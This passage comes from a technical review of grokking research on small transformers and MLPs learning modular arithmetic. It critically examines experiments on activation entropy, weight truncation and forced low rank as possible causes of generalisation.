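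With the first definition, the result may not contradict Mehendale and Chopra. The entropy paper dates grokking from 99% test accuracy, later than the usual 95%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the second fall in effective rank also began before onset, when test accuracy was already rising. A lead of 1,000 steps over 99% accuracy could therefore reflect the same overlap between falling rank and rising accuracy, although activations and weights need not change together.

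The entropy paper also describes an intervention in which the researchers mixed each example's activations with another example's, in a 90:10 ratio, at every training step. Average time to grok rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed its usual course, 28 of 30 networks grokked, after 22,664 steps on average. They conclude that entropy collapse, not the weight norm, is the main driver of generalisation.

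However, the mixing does not directly control entropy. If the examples are paired at random, mixing multiplies the variation in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each direction's share of the total stays the same, and so does the entropy. Mixing can affect entropy only by changing what the network learns, and it could easily slow learning, since each example now carries traces of another that usually has a different answer. The researchers acknowledge that side effects on training could explain the delay.

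They also state that mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the basic version of the experiment grokked. If entropy never crossed the threshold, crossing it was not necessary for grokking. If it eventually did, mixing only delayed the collapse, and slower learning may have delayed both the collapse and the generalisation.

A collapse in entropy is not sufficient for generalisation either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its activations showed almost no wave structure. In the transformers, entropy fell as the waves grew, with an average correlation of −0.82. The researchers interpret the two changes as signs of one underlying transition. On that reading, the activations concentrate in fewer directions because the addition algorithm is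 forming, and the lower entropy need not itself contribute to generalisation.

### Whether grokked weights resist truncation

If a grokked network uses few directions, it should still work when the rest are deleted. Xu (2025; not Lei's co-author), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, reports the opposite for transformers that learned three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once. For every weight matrix between the embeddings and the output layers, Xu kept only the 64 strongest directions of the change since the start of training. Average test accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 3% and 87%, depending on the size of the model and the weight decay, and was lowest with the strongest weight decay.

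Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, and their transformers kept 99% of their test accuracy with as few as 8–13 directions left in that matrix. Xu truncated all the matrices together, so small errors could add up. Xu's networks also had layer normalisation and had to perform three tasks.

A more basic difference is that Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final weights, while Xu truncated the change from the starting weights. With a weight decay of 1, Xu's smallest model grokked after about 25,000 steps. By then, weight decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights to less than a ten-billionth of their size. The change therefore contains the whole random starting matrix with its sign reversed, whatever the network has learned. Truncating the change removes part of this matrix, because a random matrix is spread over all directions. Adding the starting weights back then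 leaves a remainder that acts as noise. A network could therefore fail Xu's test even if its final matrices had very low rank.

Xu's measurements fit this explanation. On average, about half of the directions carried 90% of the squared size of each change, close to the 51% expected for a large square matrix of independent random numbers. The spread also stayed about the same at every weight decay, as expected if it comes mainly from the starting weights. Stronger decay may have made truncation more harmful because it left smaller final weights, so the same noise was larger relative to them. Truncating the final weights of these networks directly could settle the matter.

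Xu found that the training path was simple. Xu recorded all the weights throughout training and rebuilt a network with 93–99% test accuracy from the path's five main directions. Each of these directions changes many matrices together, so the path can be simple even when every matrix has high rank.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a related study of networks trained on several tasks, reports that neither truncation nor pruning preserved performance, and that scaling by as little as 5% up or down destroyed it. Scaling a matrix does not change its rank, so networks this fragile might fail a truncation test whatever their rank. The failure is therefore weak evidence that performance depends on every direction.

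Another result from the study fits poorly with the idea that simpler training paths lead to generalisation. In networks that learned three tasks, a single direction accounted for about 50–55% of the movement of the attention weights when they grokked. Networks without weight decay, which memorised and never generalised, followed a simpler path, with a single direction accounting for 70–80% of the movement.

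### Forcing low rank from the start

If falling rank drives grokking, a network with low rank from the start might grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing one of the transformer's matrices as a product of two others, with an inner dimension that limits its rank. Most of the limits they chose were above what the finished solution needs, which is about 13 directions for the MLP input matrix and 8 for the embedding. As a control, they used the same product form without a limit. They trained five networks for each setting and averaged the onset of grokking over those that grokked.

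| Highest rank allowed | MLP input matrix: grokked | Average onset | Embedding: grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

Limiting the rank of the MLP input matrix to 32 made no clear difference, and tighter limits made grokking less reliable. Limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. A few of the average grokking times are lower than the control's, but they leave out the networks that failed to grok, which were probably the slowest.

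The control matters because the product form itself affects training speed. Ordinary transformers grokked at step 10,500 on average, sooner than either control. In the squared-error MLP, the product form had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. An ordinary network grokked at about step 12,500, and one with a full-rank product form at about step 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 delayed grokking to about step 4,100, roughly two and a half times as many steps as the full-rank control took. Comparing it only with the ordinary network would wrongly suggest that low rank makes grokking three times as fast.

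Mehendale and Chopra also avoided the product form by penalising the sum of the singular values of the MLP's first-layer matrix. By step 11,500, effective rank was 79 with the penalty and 116 without it. The penalty delayed average onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200, and a penalty three times as strong prevented learning. This MLP's solution uses most of its directions, so it isn't surprising that removing them did harm.

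### Signature or cause

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. The experiments with rank limits support a narrower conclusion, that low rank from the first step does not make these networks grok earlier. Even here, the experiments could not have detected a moderate effect, because each setting had only five runs and the onset of grokking varied widely. Limiting the rank of the MLP input matrix to 32 could speed up grokking by a third without the averages clearly showing it.

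The control was also under pressure towards low rank, because weight decay on the factors of a product favours it. Mehendale and Chopra note that this pressure is strong at the transformer's weight decay of 1. The limited matrices and the control matrices all ended with an effective rank of 8–12. Since the experiment compared networks under this pressure with networks that also had a hard limit on rank, it could not show what the pressure does by itself.

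Limiting the embedding's rank from the start of training may also keep the network from reaching a solution that would fit within the limit. The finished embedding needs about eight directions for its four or so frequencies, but the network has to find those frequencies first. He and colleagues found that many frequencies compete early in training and the best-placed ones win. An embedding limited to 16 directions has room for only eight separate frequencies, so fewer can compete. A network might need many directions to find the rule and still benefit from losing the extra ones later.

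Two further experiments would test that possibility. The first would be to let a transformer memorise its training data, delete its weakest directions partway through the delay, and continue training. The second would be to keep effective rank from falling as test accuracy starts to rise. If accuracy still reached 100%, the fall could not be necessary. If accuracy stalled partway, losing directions would seem to help complete the transition. Mehendale and Chopra ran neither experiment on their transformer. Their MLP comes close to the second, because it generalised with almost no fall in rank, but it never narrowed as the transformer did.

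In *How to Tame Grokking*, however, a penalty that favoured fewer dimensions sped up grokking in some settings. That penalty acted on activations, while Mehendale and Chopra limited weights, so both results could be correct. Still, the transformer results can't rule out every kind of pressure towards fewer dimensions as a cause of grokking.

Low rank is also a different property from circuit efficiency, although Mehendale and Chopra mention the two together when they introduce their question. A matrix with one singular value of 10 has the same norm as a matrix with 100 singular values of 1, so two circuits can have equal norms and very different ranks. The two properties can also conflict. In the earlier example of addition modulo 7, one wave had to be about three times as large as three waves combined to give the same gap between right and wrong answers. But the single wave takes up two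 directions in the embedding, while the three waves take up six. Weight decay might therefore favour the solution with the higher rank, and a limit on rank could exclude the more efficient circuit. So the failure of rank limits to speed up grokking is not evidence against the theory that networks come to generalise because generalising circuits are more efficient.
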